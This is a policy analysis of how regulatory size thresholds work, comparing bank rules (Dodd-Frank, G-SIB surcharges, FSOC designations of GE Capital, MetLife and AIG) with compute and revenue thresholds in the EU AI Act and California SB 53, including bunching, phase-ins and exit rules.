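This bank has no financial reason to be between $10 billion and $11.9 billion. It can stay just below the threshold, or buy another bank and end up well above it. If many banks reason this way, unusually many will be just below the threshold and unusually few just above it. Economists call the excess below the threshold bunching.

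Research on Dodd-Frank broadly fits this prediction. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act Size Thresholds*, compared banks' behaviour before and after the act and found that those just below the thresholds had slowed their growth. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used the bunching to estimate how much the rules cost, since banks that give up more profit to stay small must expect to lose more by crossing. The estimated costs were substantial but significantly lower than banks' own estimates.

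Their method measures only the costs that banks can avoid by staying small. A bank may also have strategic reasons to grow that outweigh those costs, in which case the method would understate the cost of the rules. Still, the difference is a reason to be wary of setting a threshold based on companies' own cost estimates.

Two bank mergers, one completed and one abandoned, illustrate a jump over the $50 billion threshold. CIT, a lender with less than $50 billion in assets, bought OneWest Bank in 2015 and became a bank with well over $60 billion. New York Community Bancorp had kept its average assets just below $50 billion when it agreed, in the same year, to buy Astoria Financial, which had about $15 billion. The two called off the deal at the end of 2016. New York Community then stayed below the threshold until Congress raised it in 2018, and passed $50 billion that year. Banks merge for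 many reasons, so neither case proves that the threshold was decisive, but a bank that faces higher costs above a threshold has an obvious reason to grow enough to justify them when it crosses.

### Lasting restraint and temporary shrinking

The way a bank could avoid these thresholds depended on how regulators measured its assets. The debit card cap depends on a bank's assets on 31 December, so a bank slightly above $10 billion could escape it for another year by selling assets in the last weeks of December. For the $50 billion threshold, regulators averaged a bank's assets over four quarters, so a bank had to stay small for most of the year to avoid it, which meant turning down loans or deposits it would otherwise have accepted.

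Lasting restraint reduces risk, but a bank that shrinks for a few days is as dangerous as before for the rest of the year. Better Markets cites research on G-SIBs near a bucket threshold that cut their repo business in the last four trading days of the year. Even lasting restraint isn't always desirable. The G-SIB surcharge works as intended when the world's largest banks grow more slowly, but when a well-run regional bank stops lending at $9.9 billion, its customers lose a lender and the financial system gains very little safety.

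Studies disagree somewhat about how much the G-SIB rules have lastingly restrained banks. Violon, Durant and Toader (2017) found that designated banks slowed the growth of their balance sheets compared with other large banks. Markus Behn and Alexander Schramm, who studied large loans made jointly by several banks, found no effect on the overall supply of credit, although the designated banks moved towards safer borrowers. Both findings can be right, because a bank can hold fewer securities and do less business with other banks while lending companies as much as before. The evidence that G-SIBs shrink at year-end is stronger than the evidence that the surcharges have made them permanently smaller.

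### Where the AI rules have cliffs

The European and Californian rules have one cliff in compute each, and California adds one in revenue.

| Threshold | Duties that begin at once | What already softens the step |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Notification, adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity; open-source exemptions end | The provider can argue that its model is an exception |
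| 10^26 operations (California) | Published information on new frontier models, incident reports | The heavier duties also require high revenue |
| $500 million in revenue, for a frontier developer (California) | Published risk framework, summaries of risk from internal use | The test uses the previous year's revenue, so the developer has some warning |

Some of the costs are easy to estimate. At the UK institute's prices, even several hundred runs of a difficult cyber test cost less than $100,000. Continuous monitoring like OpenAI's is more expensive. Staff and security probably cost more than the tests, but many developers would pay for much of this anyway, and the cliff includes only the additional cost.

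The same compliance cost is a much larger share of training costs at the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP than at California's threshold of 10^26. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run then costs about $14 million at the EU's threshold and about $140 million at California's. If the duties add $6 million, they add 43% to the cost of the smaller run but only 4% to the larger one. A start-up that can barely afford the smaller run would have good reason to stop just below the EU's threshold.

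Stopping just below the threshold might also set a developer back very little. Suppose it plans a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP and cuts it to 9.9 × 10^24. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, about three weeks of progress would make up for the lost compute. Cutting a run of 2 × 10^25 to the same level would take more than seven months to make up. The setback is therefore small only for models that would have ended up slightly above the threshold. If the developer's training runs grow 3.5-fold a year, its next model will be far above the threshold.

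The revenue threshold is much harder to stay below. A company that earned $490 million last year and is on course to double its revenue would have to turn away $480 million in sales to stay at $500 million. It could not plausibly save enough on risk frameworks to justify that. A company with stable revenue could stay below the threshold by delaying a few contracts, but few leading AI developers have stable revenue.

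### Whether developers hold back training runs

Public compute figures can't show whether a developer deliberately kept a training run below a threshold. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 FLOP, but it may have kept them small because smaller models are cheaper and faster to run. Anthropic has also asked for a lower federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would be surprising if it were trying to stay out of the tier.

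Bunching is also harder to detect among models than among banks. Better Markets counts 4,328 US banks and savings institutions that are not part of a G-SIB, and although only a small share of them are near $10 billion, researchers can follow those for many years. By the formula based on Kumar and Manning's data, with the largest run taking 16% of the year's training compute, the expected number of new models between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP is:

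ln(1.25) ÷ 0.16 ≈ 1.4 models a year

Three or four models in that range could easily be a coincidence. Many developers also don't publish their compute, and an outsider's estimate can be wrong by more than the width of the range. A regulator could learn more by asking for the planned compute before each large run and comparing it with the final figure. If a developer had reserved chips for 1.3 × 10^26 operations and stopped at 9.8 × 10^25, the regulator could ask why. The reason may be innocent, such as that the model had stopped improving.

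### Ways to soften the edge

Suppose the full duties cost a developer $6 million a year: $3 million for evaluations and audits, $2 million for security, and $1 million for reporting. The table shows how four devices would change the step.

| Design | Yearly cost just below the threshold | Yearly cost just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | $0 | $6 million |
| Evaluations and audits that grow with compute | $0 | $3 million, rising to $6 million |
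| Light reporting tier below the threshold | $1 million | $6 million |
| One-year phase-in for evaluations and audits | $0 | $3 million in the first year, then $6 million |
| Second criterion, such as revenue | $0 | $0 for small developers, $6 million for large ones |

Graduated duties are most similar to the Federal Reserve's narrower bands. A regulator could require a basic set of tests at 10^25 FLOP, more attempts and stronger elicitation at 3 × 10^25, and an independent evaluation at 10^26. Developers would then gain less by stopping just short of any one threshold. But danger doesn't necessarily grow with compute above the first threshold, so a small but unusually capable model could get the lightest tests. Any serious result in the basic tests should therefore trigger the full set, regardless of compute.

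A light reporting tier below the main threshold wouldn't do much to reduce the jump in obligations there, but it would show the regulator which developers are approaching it. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP already have documentation duties, but they don't have to notify the Commission. If they had to report the planned and final compute of every model above 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission could see directly whether models bunch just below the main threshold, and would have better data for its next revision. Developers could also stay below the reporting threshold, but few would give up much compute to avoid filing a report.

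Phase-in periods give a company time to hire staff and find an auditor. The EU gave providers two years for models already on the market in August 2025. Such a delay would defeat the purpose for new models, because a frontier model can fall well behind within a year. It makes more sense to start the phase-in period when the developer plans the training run. A developer that gives notice six months before release can use that time to prepare, and the duties can apply in full on the day of release.

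A second criterion, such as a revenue test, protects the developers least able to pay for compliance, but developers that meet both criteria still face the same jump in obligations. It also gives companies a second figure to try to keep below a threshold. A regulator could keep the power to designate individual models, as the EU does, to cover a dangerous model from a small developer.

These devices can be combined, and the first two fit together particularly well. But combining them would make the rules more complicated, and a small developer may find one clear threshold easier to deal with than four mild ones. Exit margins solve a different problem. They set a lower level for leaving a tier than for entering it, which keeps a firm from moving in and out repeatedly.

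### Duties that are hard to divide

Evaluations are easy to scale because a tester can run more or fewer of them. Protecting a model's weights, the parameters needed to run a copy, is harder to scale. A thief needs only one way in, so a developer that secures its data centre but not its employees' accounts has paid for a large part of the protection but may get very little of it. Stolen weights also can't be recalled, so stronger security later can't undo a theft, whereas a bank that is short of capital can raise more the next year.

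The cost of protecting a model doesn't grow smoothly with compute. A developer's security measures usually cover the whole computer cluster and everyone with access to it, whether the model took 1.1 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 FLOP. These measures have to be in place before training ends, because a nearly finished model can be almost as valuable to a thief as the final one.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the attackers a developer can withstand, from amateurs to the most capable states. A law could require a higher level for more dangerous models, but moving up a level can mean new hardware, stricter access rules and months of work, so the burden would still jump at each level. For security duties, a regulator can do more by warning developers early than by trying to make the jumps smaller. Developers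 plan their compute well ahead, so they can then build the required security into the cluster before the training run begins.

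## Rules for leaving a tier

A firm or model can leave a tier because it has changed, because the threshold has moved, or because the authority has reversed its decision. A bank that sells a large business, for example, may fall below the threshold. When Congress raised the threshold for banks in 2018, every bank in the stricter tier with less than $100 billion in assets left it at once, whether or not it was well run. US regulators have also released a few financial firms case by case, after deciding that they no longer belonged in the stricter tier.

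The evidence needed depends on why a firm leaves the tier. If the firm has changed, the regulator needs to know whether the change will last. If the threshold has moved, no particular firm has become safer, so the reasons for moving it have to hold for every firm that leaves. If the authority has changed its mind, it needs reasons a court can check.

The first kind of exit is hard to use for AI models because a model's training compute never falls, even if the developer trains away an ability or most users stop using it.

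### How banks and online platforms leave

Exit rules differ in who starts the process, who must prove what, how long a firm must stay below the threshold and when its duties end. The simplest rules are automatic. Under the Federal Reserve's 2019 rules, a bank enters the tier that begins at $100 billion when its assets average at least that much over four quarters, but it leaves only after four consecutive quarters below that amount. If a bank's assets are $98 billion, $103 billion, $97 billion and $96 billion in successive quarters, the average is $98.5 billion. A bank outside the tier would stay out with these figures, but a bank already in it would need at least two more quarters below $100 billion to leave.

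Capital surcharges for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) work the other way round, since a decrease takes effect a year sooner than an increase. This makes sense for capital, which takes time to raise, but it would suit dangerous AI systems poorly. A developer can prepare for new duties while it plans the training run, and it can't take back a model it has released too early.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to carry out yearly risk assessments and pay for independent audits. The Commission ends a platform's designation once the platform has had fewer than 45 million monthly users for an uninterrupted year, and the stricter duties stop four months after the Commission notifies the company. Stripchat, a pornographic site designated in December 2023, left the tier this way in 2025.

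The Digital Markets Act regulates "gatekeepers", large companies whose services connect businesses with consumers. The Commission can reconsider a designation at any time if the facts have changed substantially or it relied on wrong information, and it must review gatekeepers at least every three years. In March 2024 Meta asked the Commission to remove Facebook Marketplace's designation. The Commission agreed in April 2025, because Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024 after Meta acted against commercial selling there.

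Meta thus left the rules for its service by changing how people used it, which is legitimate as long as the change lasts. A provider of an AI model could try something similar, because the AI Act also treats 10,000 business users as a sign of wide reach. But the Act counts *registered* users, so the provider might have to close accounts as well as discourage their use.

| Rule | Who starts the process | What counts | Time below the threshold | When relief begins |
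|---|---|---|---|---|
| US G-SIB surcharge | Automatic | A lower score | One yearly assessment | The next January |
| Large US banks | Automatic | Lower assets | Four consecutive quarters | After the fourth quarter |
| Digital Services Act | Commission | Fewer than 45 million monthly users | One uninterrupted year | Four months after notice |
| Digital Markets Act | Company or Commission | A substantial change in the facts, or wrong information | No fixed period | With the decision |
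| AI Act, rebuttal | Provider, when it notifies | Proof that the model is an exception | Not applicable | When the provider learns of the acceptance |
| AI Act, designated model | Provider, after six months | New and detailed reasons | No fixed period | Not specified |
| California, large developer | Automatic | Revenue of $500 million or less | One calendar year | The next January |

### Contesting the EU's presumption

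A provider whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP can argue, when it notifies the European Commission, that the model does not belong in the upper tier. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it will handle such arguments. The guidelines don't bind providers or courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The provider has to prove its case, with arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It would usually argue, with support from benchmark results, that the model is well behind the most advanced ones. If training isn't finished, the provider can submit forecasts. The Commission also considers how far the model is above the threshold, so the presumption would presumably be easier to rebut for a model of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one of 9 × 10^25.

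A provider can't get a model with high-impact capabilities out of the tier by showing that it has safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. This rule is sound because the tier requires the provider to maintain those safeguards, and a provider that left the tier because of them could then remove them.

The duties continue while the Commission decides. If it accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. Article 52 sets no deadline for the answer. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision and let it respond. A provider that notifies before the training run may have an answer by the time it releases the model, but its arguments have to rely on forecasts.

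Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if it learns that the information behind the decision was seriously wrong or incomplete. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later under the criteria in Annex XIII.

A provider that wrongly assumes its model is exempt risks a large fine, which would hurt a small company most. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a start-up with €40 million in annual revenue, the maximum would be more than a third of that revenue.

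### Reassessing a designated model

Article 52(5) contains a separate procedure for models the Commission has designated individually. The provider can ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after the designation, and must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since then. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

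If the Commission designates a model on 1 March 2027, the provider can first request a reassessment from 1 September. If the Commission upholds the designation on 1 December, the provider can submit another request from 1 June 2028. The Commission must take each request into account, but in the text it publishes, it only "may" decide to reassess, so the provider has no right to a new assessment.

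Requiring new reasons keeps a provider from repeating the same argument every six months. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong can challenge it in the EU's courts, normally within two months. If the Commission designated a model because of its reach, a fall in users would be a new reason. The arrival of much stronger models should also qualify, since it changes how the designated model compares with the frontier, but the article is unclear on this.

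The Commission can also designate a model because its provider failed to report that the model had crossed the compute threshold. The provider's duties then date back to when the model crossed the threshold, and the provider may be fined. Article 52(5) doesn't cover this kind of designation, so the provider has no stated right to a later reassessment.

### When a model above 10^25 FLOP falls behind

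Many models will enter the tier without dispute. For example, a provider might release a leading model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, notify the Commission and accept the duties. Two years later, the model is ordinary but customers still use it, and the provider would like to argue that the model no longer belongs in the tier.

The provider can use neither procedure. It can contest the presumption only "with its notification", which it sent two years ago, and reassessment is for models that the Commission has designated. The guidelines describe no other procedure, and the July 2026 amendments did not add one.

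The European Commission accepts that "high-impact capabilities" are not a fixed level, so an old model should stop meeting the definition at some point. The provider could reasonably argue that this has happened, but the presumption based on the model's compute still applies, and the provider has no formal way to rebut it. Article 52(6) obliges the Commission to keep its list of models up to date, which suggests that some should come off the list, but it doesn't explain how.

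The provider is left with a few weaker options:

- It can wait for the Commission to raise the threshold. At 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover the model, although the Commission could still designate it.
- It can write to the Commission and ask it to remove the model from the tier, without any deadline for a reply.
- It can withdraw the model from the EU market.

Going to court would be difficult for this provider, because it never contested the classification and so has no rejection to challenge.

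A model that the Commission has examined individually can be reviewed again after six months, but a model that entered the tier because of its calculated training compute cannot. Calculated compute is cruder evidence than an individual examination, so the case for a later review is at least as strong for models that entered that way.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recognized part of this problem in July 2025, when they asked the Commission for a "rapid and reliable" way to contest the presumption. Their statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says they had written the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. Extending Article 52(5) to every model in the tier would give older models a way to leave, but would require amending the AI Act.

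### Lighter duties without leaving

The Code of Practice offers some relief to models that stay in the tier. Under Appendix 2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a provider can show that a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It has to meet three conditions:

- It foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the risk in question.
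- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- It knows of no difference in design, tools or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

The provider makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, with a safety margin for uncertainty. A model could therefore qualify for lighter requirements on biological risk and still have to meet the full requirements on cyberattacks.

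A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a developer that trains three sibling models, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and releases them together. If the developer has shown that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet, it can skip the external evaluation of Sonnet. It also doesn't have to give independent researchers free access to Sonnet or publish a summary of its report on the model. It still has to identify risks, run lighter tests and report serious incidents.

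The provider must know the reference model well. The Code assumes it knows its own models, but a start-up couldn't normally use a rival's closed model as a reference. Most reference models must also have gone through a full risk assessment, which should keep a provider from justifying a long series of models, each slightly stronger than the last. Models already on the market when the Code appeared can serve as references without one, unless there are reasonable grounds to think their risks are unacceptable. This exception was probably a practical concession, and it should matter less as those models disappear.

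If the reference model loses its status, for example because testers discover a danger in it, the provider has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. That is a long time when millions of people may be using the provider's model, especially if the new evidence about the reference model may also apply to the provider's.

A separate rule in the Code exempts a model from security duties if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free. As open models improve, more closed models will become exempt automatically. Regulators should compare each dangerous ability separately, since a model can be worse than an open one overall and still be better at hacking.

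### Whether a Californian frontier developer can stop being one

Large status in California depends on the previous year's revenue, so it can end or return each January without any application or decision.

Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer that loses this status no longer has to maintain and follow a published risk framework, include risk assessments in its transparency reports, or send the state its summaries about internal use, which are normally due every three months. The framework has to cover protection against the theft of unreleased model weights. A company that loses the status because its revenue has collapsed is therefore released from its duty to follow a published security plan at a time when it may be cutting its security staff.

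The lower tier is much harder to leave. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of SB 53, which defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of," a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use," enough computing power to train it. Once a company has completed such a run, its status as a frontier developer does not expire.

The word "intends" may allow a developer to leave the tier by abandoning a large training run. Suppose a company starts a run planned at 1.2 × 10^26 operations and abandons it at 4 × 10^25. It has not used enough computing power to qualify and no longer intends to. If it has never trained another frontier model, it appears to stop being a frontier developer on the day it gives up the plan. It did initiate the training of a frontier model, but the law also requires that a developer has used, or intends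 to use, enough computing power.

Permanent status places very little burden on a retired developer. The developer needs a transparency report only if it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It must still report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This reporting is useful because people may go on using the developer's models for years.

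The law is less clear when a developer sells a model. The reporting duty covers incidents involving "its frontier models", and the seller could argue that the model is no longer its own. The buyer hasn't trained anything, so it may not be a frontier developer. In that case nobody would have to report an incident.

Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the yearly recommendations from California's Department of Technology should keep the definition of a frontier developer to those "who are themselves at the frontier". A company that trained one large model and then stopped is not at the frontier. The department could recommend that frontier developer status expire after a few years without a new frontier model, and that whoever controls the old model be responsible for reporting incidents.

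### Exit margins and waiting periods

With a 20% exit margin, a developer enters a tier when it rises above the threshold but leaves only when it falls below 0.8 times the threshold. A waiting period instead requires the developer to stay below the threshold for a certain time before leaving.

Suppose a law classifies developers each year by the largest model they trained that year. One developer's largest model is 1.2, 0.95, 1.05, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.7 times the threshold in six successive years. The table shows the developer's status after each yearly measurement. Under the two-year wait, the developer leaves the tier at its second consecutive measurement below the threshold.

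| Year | Largest model ÷ threshold | Plain threshold | 20% exit margin | Two-year wait | Margin and wait combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | In | In | In | In |
| 2 | 0.95 | Out | In | In | In |
| 3 | 1.05 | In | In | In | In |
| 4 | 0.9 | Out | In | In | In |
| 5 | 0.85 | Out | In | Out | In |
| 6 | 0.7 | Out | Out | Out | In |

Under the plain threshold, the developer's status changes three times in three years. It might dismiss its evaluators in year 2 and have to hire new ones in year 3. Either the margin or the wait avoids this, but each keeps the developer in the tier longer. If the duties cost $6 million a year, the developer pays $12 million under the plain threshold, $24 million with the wait and $30 million with the margin. With both, it pays $36 million and is still in the tier.

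These rules also treat similar companies differently. In year 4, a newcomer whose largest model is at 0.9 has no duties, while this developer has all of them. The difference is easier to defend if the developer's older, larger models are still in use. If it has withdrawn them, the main justification is that it might soon train another large model, and that justification becomes less convincing every year that it doesn't.

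A 20% margin may be reasonable for bank assets, which change slowly, but it does very little against a threshold that moves with the frontier. If the threshold rises 3.5-fold a year, a model that starts exactly at the threshold falls to 0.8 times the threshold after:

ln(1.25) ÷ ln(3.5) = 0.18 years, or about two months

To delay the exit by a year, the regulator would have to set the exit level at 0.29 times the threshold (1 ÷ 3.5), a margin of 71%. A waiting period is easier to choose and explain. But two years would be long, because the model would be at less than a tenth of the threshold when it left. One year, as in the Digital Services Act, seems a better starting point for a threshold that moves this fast.

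For capability thresholds, the margin should mainly cover errors in testing. The regulator can also require two low results in a row. In the earlier example, a model whose true score was slightly above the threshold had a 31% chance of scoring below it in one run. It would score below the threshold in two independent runs about 10% of the time. The second test adds much less if both use the same weak prompts, so a different team should run it.

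### When a reduced capability should count

Suppose a developer trains two versions of a new model and, to limit misuse, removes material about cyberattacks from one version's training data. The developer's previous model scored 36% on a hacking test. The new model scores 90% without the filtering and 81% with it, so the filtering removes only a sixth of the improvement.

The regulator has set a capability threshold of 85% on this test and has put the model in the stricter tier. The developer now offers only the filtered version and asks the regulator to remove it from the tier. With no exit margin, the model would leave the tier, although it could still do most of what had worried the regulator. With a 20% exit margin, the score would have to fall below 68%, so the model would stay in the tier.

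If the developer publishes the model's weights, others may restore the ability by training the model on the kind of material that the developer removed. The regulator should measure the score after experts have tried to do this with a realistic budget. The reduction should count if the score stays well below the exit level after a serious effort, but not if the experts can get it back to 90% for a few thousand dollars.

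The EU documents leave some doubt about whether a provider can cite the filtering of training data as a reason to exclude a model. The Code, in the version reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, lists filtering as a safety mitigation, and the European Commission doesn't accept mitigations as a reason for exclusion. But the Commission also advises providers to describe how they selected their training data, because this may affect what the model can do. These positions are consistent if a provider can rely on evidence that the model lacks an ability, but not merely on having tried to remove it. A score of 81% would be weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

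Even if a model lost all its hacking skill, that would justify ending only the duties that deal with cyberattacks, because the model could still help with biological weapons or act without adequate human control. When a tier covers several dangers, the rules should either release a model only when it is below the exit level for all of them or let the duties for each danger end separately.

### Duties that outlast exit

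Copies of a developer's models still exist after the developer leaves a tier. Customers may run them on their own servers, and nobody can recall published weights. Some duties therefore need to continue after exit, while others lose their purpose.

The Code already ties several duties to the life of a model. Providers keep their technical documentation for at least ten years after releasing the model, and incident records for at least five. They monitor the model until they retire it from the market, and protect its weights until they publish or securely delete them. But the Code's commitments apply to models with systemic risk, so it is unclear how many still apply if a model leaves the tier while still on sale.

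The duty to report serious incidents also ends when the Commission releases a model from the EU's upper tier, even if thousands of companies still use it. Until then, the provider has two days to report that the model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. California's permanent definition works better here, because a frontier developer has to report incidents for as long as it exists.

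A regulator could give each duty its own end date:

| Duty | Reasonable end |
|---|---|
| Regular evaluations and risk reports | When the model leaves the tier |
| Protection of the weights | When the developer has securely deleted or published them |
| Incident reports | When the model is no longer in use, or after a fixed period if its weights are public |
| Notice of new tools or further training | When the developer stops offering the model |
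| Records of tests and incidents | Five to ten years after release or the last incident |

In the earlier example of duties costing $6 million a year, leaving the tier would immediately save the developer the $3 million for evaluations and audits, but it would keep paying much of the $2 million for security until it deleted the weights. This would give a developer a good reason to delete a model it no longer sells, which would also remove the risk of theft.

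Leaving a tier shouldn't cancel responsibility for earlier breaches. In May 2025, the Commission announced that Stripchat would leave the stricter tier and, on the same day, opened formal proceedings against the company over the protection of children on its site.

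## Disputed removals: insurers, GE Capital and banks

GE Capital, MetLife, AIG and Prudential, four large American financial companies, left a stricter regulatory tier between 2016 and 2018. A council of regulators had designated each one after a long study, and there was no published score to bring below a cutoff, so release depended on whether the council's reasons still held. Nearly everyone agreed that they no longer held for GE Capital, but the other three cases were disputed.

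### The Council's power

The Dodd-Frank Act set up the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which can place a financial company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision, with stricter rules on capital, liquidity and risk management. The Council's ten voting members are the Treasury Secretary (who chairs it), the heads of eight other federal agencies, and an independent insurance expert.

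The law allows this on either of two grounds. The distress standard is met if serious financial trouble at the company could threaten US financial stability. The activities standard is met if the company's size, connections or mix of business could do so even if it stayed healthy. The Council relied on the distress standard in all four cases. It has to consider ten factors, such as debt and existing regulation, but the law does not set their weights.

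A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members "then serving", and the chair must be among them. The Council must re-evaluate each designation at least once a year and end it if the same majority finds that the company no longer meets either standard. On a full Council, four voting members, or the chair alone, can keep a designation in place. The company does not have to give new reasons to get the annual review, unlike the provider of a designated model under the AI Act.

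### GE Capital

GE Capital was the finance arm of the industrial company General Electric (GE). In 2012 it issued more commercial paper, a type of short-term debt, than any other company in the United States. Buyers of commercial paper, such as money market funds, can quickly stop lending. The Council designated GE Capital in July 2013, mainly because it feared that these lenders would pull out in a crisis, forcing GE Capital to sell assets so fast that prices fell for everyone.

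In April 2015 GE announced that it would sell most of the business. GE Capital had begun meeting the regulators' staff earlier that year to discuss how its plans might reduce the risk. It asked for release on 31 March 2016, and the Council agreed on 28 June. The figures come from the public explanation by the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2016):

| Measure | End of 2012 | Early 2016 |
|---|---|---|
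| Commercial paper | $43 billion | $5 billion |
| All short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion |
| Loans and leases to customers | $277 billion | $72 billion |
| Long-term debt | $269 billion | $159 billion |
| Highly liquid assets, as a share of all assets | 10% | 29% |

GE Capital's total assets had fallen by more than half, and by the end of 2015 no money market fund held its commercial paper. These changes directly addressed the dangers the Council had described in 2013.

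The Council acknowledged that GE Capital was still complex and could be difficult to wind up. GE had guaranteed most of GE Capital's debt, so lenders now depended on GE instead. Because GE Capital had sold its American banks, no US agency would supervise the whole company after its release. But the Council decided that what was left of the company could not threaten the financial system.

Later events support that judgement. In January 2018 GE disclosed that GE Capital would have to add about $15 billion to its reserves for old insurance policies over seven years. GE's shareholders lost heavily, but the losses did not spread through the financial system.

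The Council voted unanimously, with one member recused, to rescind GE Capital's designation, according to Investment Executive. Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew called designation a "two-way process", as quoted in *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*. The Bipartisan Policy Center asked whether another company would have to change as drastically as GE Capital had, or whether "something less dramatic" would be enough. The Council had never published a target, so nobody could tell how much change it required.

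### MetLife

The Council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014 by nine votes to one, after 12 staff meetings with the company and more than 21,000 pages of submissions. MetLife sued. In March 2016 a federal district judge, Collyer (2016), in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, cancelled the designation on these grounds:

- **Vulnerability.** The Council's 2012 guidance provided for an assessment of how vulnerable a company was to distress. For MetLife, the Council assumed the distress and studied only its effects, while denying that it had changed its approach.
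- **Damage.** The guidance defined a threat as one severe enough to do significant damage to the economy. The Council added up how much others had at stake without estimating what they would lose. It observed, for example, that holders of $30.6 billion in MetLife-backed securities "could sustain losses", and it refused to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from its totals.
- **Cost.** The Council refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer held that a 2015 Supreme Court decision on environmental rules made this unlawful.

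The Council's argument on vulnerability was reasonable. It said that a test based on the likelihood of distress would be "unduly high and falsely precise", and regulators did fail to predict which companies would collapse in 2008. The G-SIB score also leaves out likelihood. But the argument departed from the Council's own guidance, which the Council could have changed openly, giving its reasons.

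The ruling did not find that MetLife was safe. It also had nothing to do with changes at the company, although MetLife did shrink by nearly 20% when it spun off its retail business, as the law professor Kress notes in *The Last SIFI*. (A SIFI is a systemically important financial institution.)

The government appealed, and the appeals court heard arguments in October 2016. After a new president took office in January 2017, the court paused the case while the Treasury reviewed the designation process, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *MetLife SIFI lawsuit dismissed FSOC designation process may change*. The two sides then settled, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit (2018) dismissed the appeal at their joint request, so no higher court reviewed Collyer's reasoning.

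Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said in a Treasury statement that the settlement was consistent with the recommendation of "a majority of FSOC voting members". The Council would have needed a two-thirds vote to end the designation on its own. A government that controls the litigation can therefore let a designation lapse with less support than the law requires for ending one.

### AIG

The insurer AIG needed a federal rescue of about $180 billion in the 2008 crisis. The Council voted unanimously to designate it in July 2013, and reviews in 2014 and 2015 found too little change to justify a release. In November 2016 AIG told the Council it was not contesting its status. It asked for release in July 2017, under the new administration, and the Council released it on 29 September.

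AIG's assets fell from $1,048 billion in 2007 to $549 billion in 2012 and $498 billion in 2016, according to the Financial Stability Oversight Council's published explanation. About nine-tenths of the decline came before the Council designated AIG, and the company shrank only 9% afterward. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that 2007 was the wrong benchmark because the Council had already taken the earlier decline into account when it designated AIG.

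Other changes since 2012 were larger. AIG's debt fell by 58%, and more than half of that drop came from selling an aircraft-leasing company. AIG also sold its mortgage insurer and cut back its derivatives and securities lending. Other financial firms would therefore lose less if AIG failed, and their potential losses had been one of the Council's two main concerns.

The other concern was that customers would withdraw money from life insurance and annuities, forcing AIG to sell bonds in a falling market. Here the Council mostly changed its reasoning. In 2013 it had assumed that frightened customers might withdraw their money even if they faced fees or tax penalties. In 2017 it gave those fees and penalties more weight, studied how customers had behaved in past insurance failures, and concluded that forced sales would probably be smaller.

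A made-up example shows how to separate the two kinds of change. Suppose an insurer has $100 billion in policies that customers can cash in, and the regulator expects customers to withdraw half of that money in a crisis, so the insurer would have to raise $50 billion. Four years later it has $95 billion in such policies, and the regulator now expects customers to withdraw only 20%, or $19 billion.

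| | Old assumption (50%) | New assumption (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Company at entry | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| Company at exit | $47.5 billion | $19 billion |

Under the old assumption, the company's shrinkage would have lowered the estimate by $2.5 billion. The other $28.5 billion of the drop comes from the new assumption. Outsiders can't do this calculation for AIG, because the Council blacked out the amounts to protect confidential information.

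In the members' views published by the Financial Stability Oversight Council, Martin Gruenberg, then head of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, made the strongest case against the new analysis. He argued that it relied on failures of much smaller insurers in calmer times, and that AIG's life insurance and annuity business had grown. Mark McWatters, head of the credit union regulator, replied that the new analysis was more nuanced and "likely more correct". Both could be right, since the 2013 assumption also had little evidence behind it. No insurer of AIG's size had gone through a run without government help.

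They also disagreed about the purpose of the yearly review. The Council had said in 2012 that reviews would focus on material changes in the company or its markets. Roy Woodall, the insurance expert, thought this might not fit the law, under which the only question is whether the company could pose a threat. His reading would allow the Council to release a company because the Council's first analysis was wrong. That seems the better reading of the law, but the Council needs to explain such a release at least as fully as one based on changes in the company.

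### Six votes out of nine or ten

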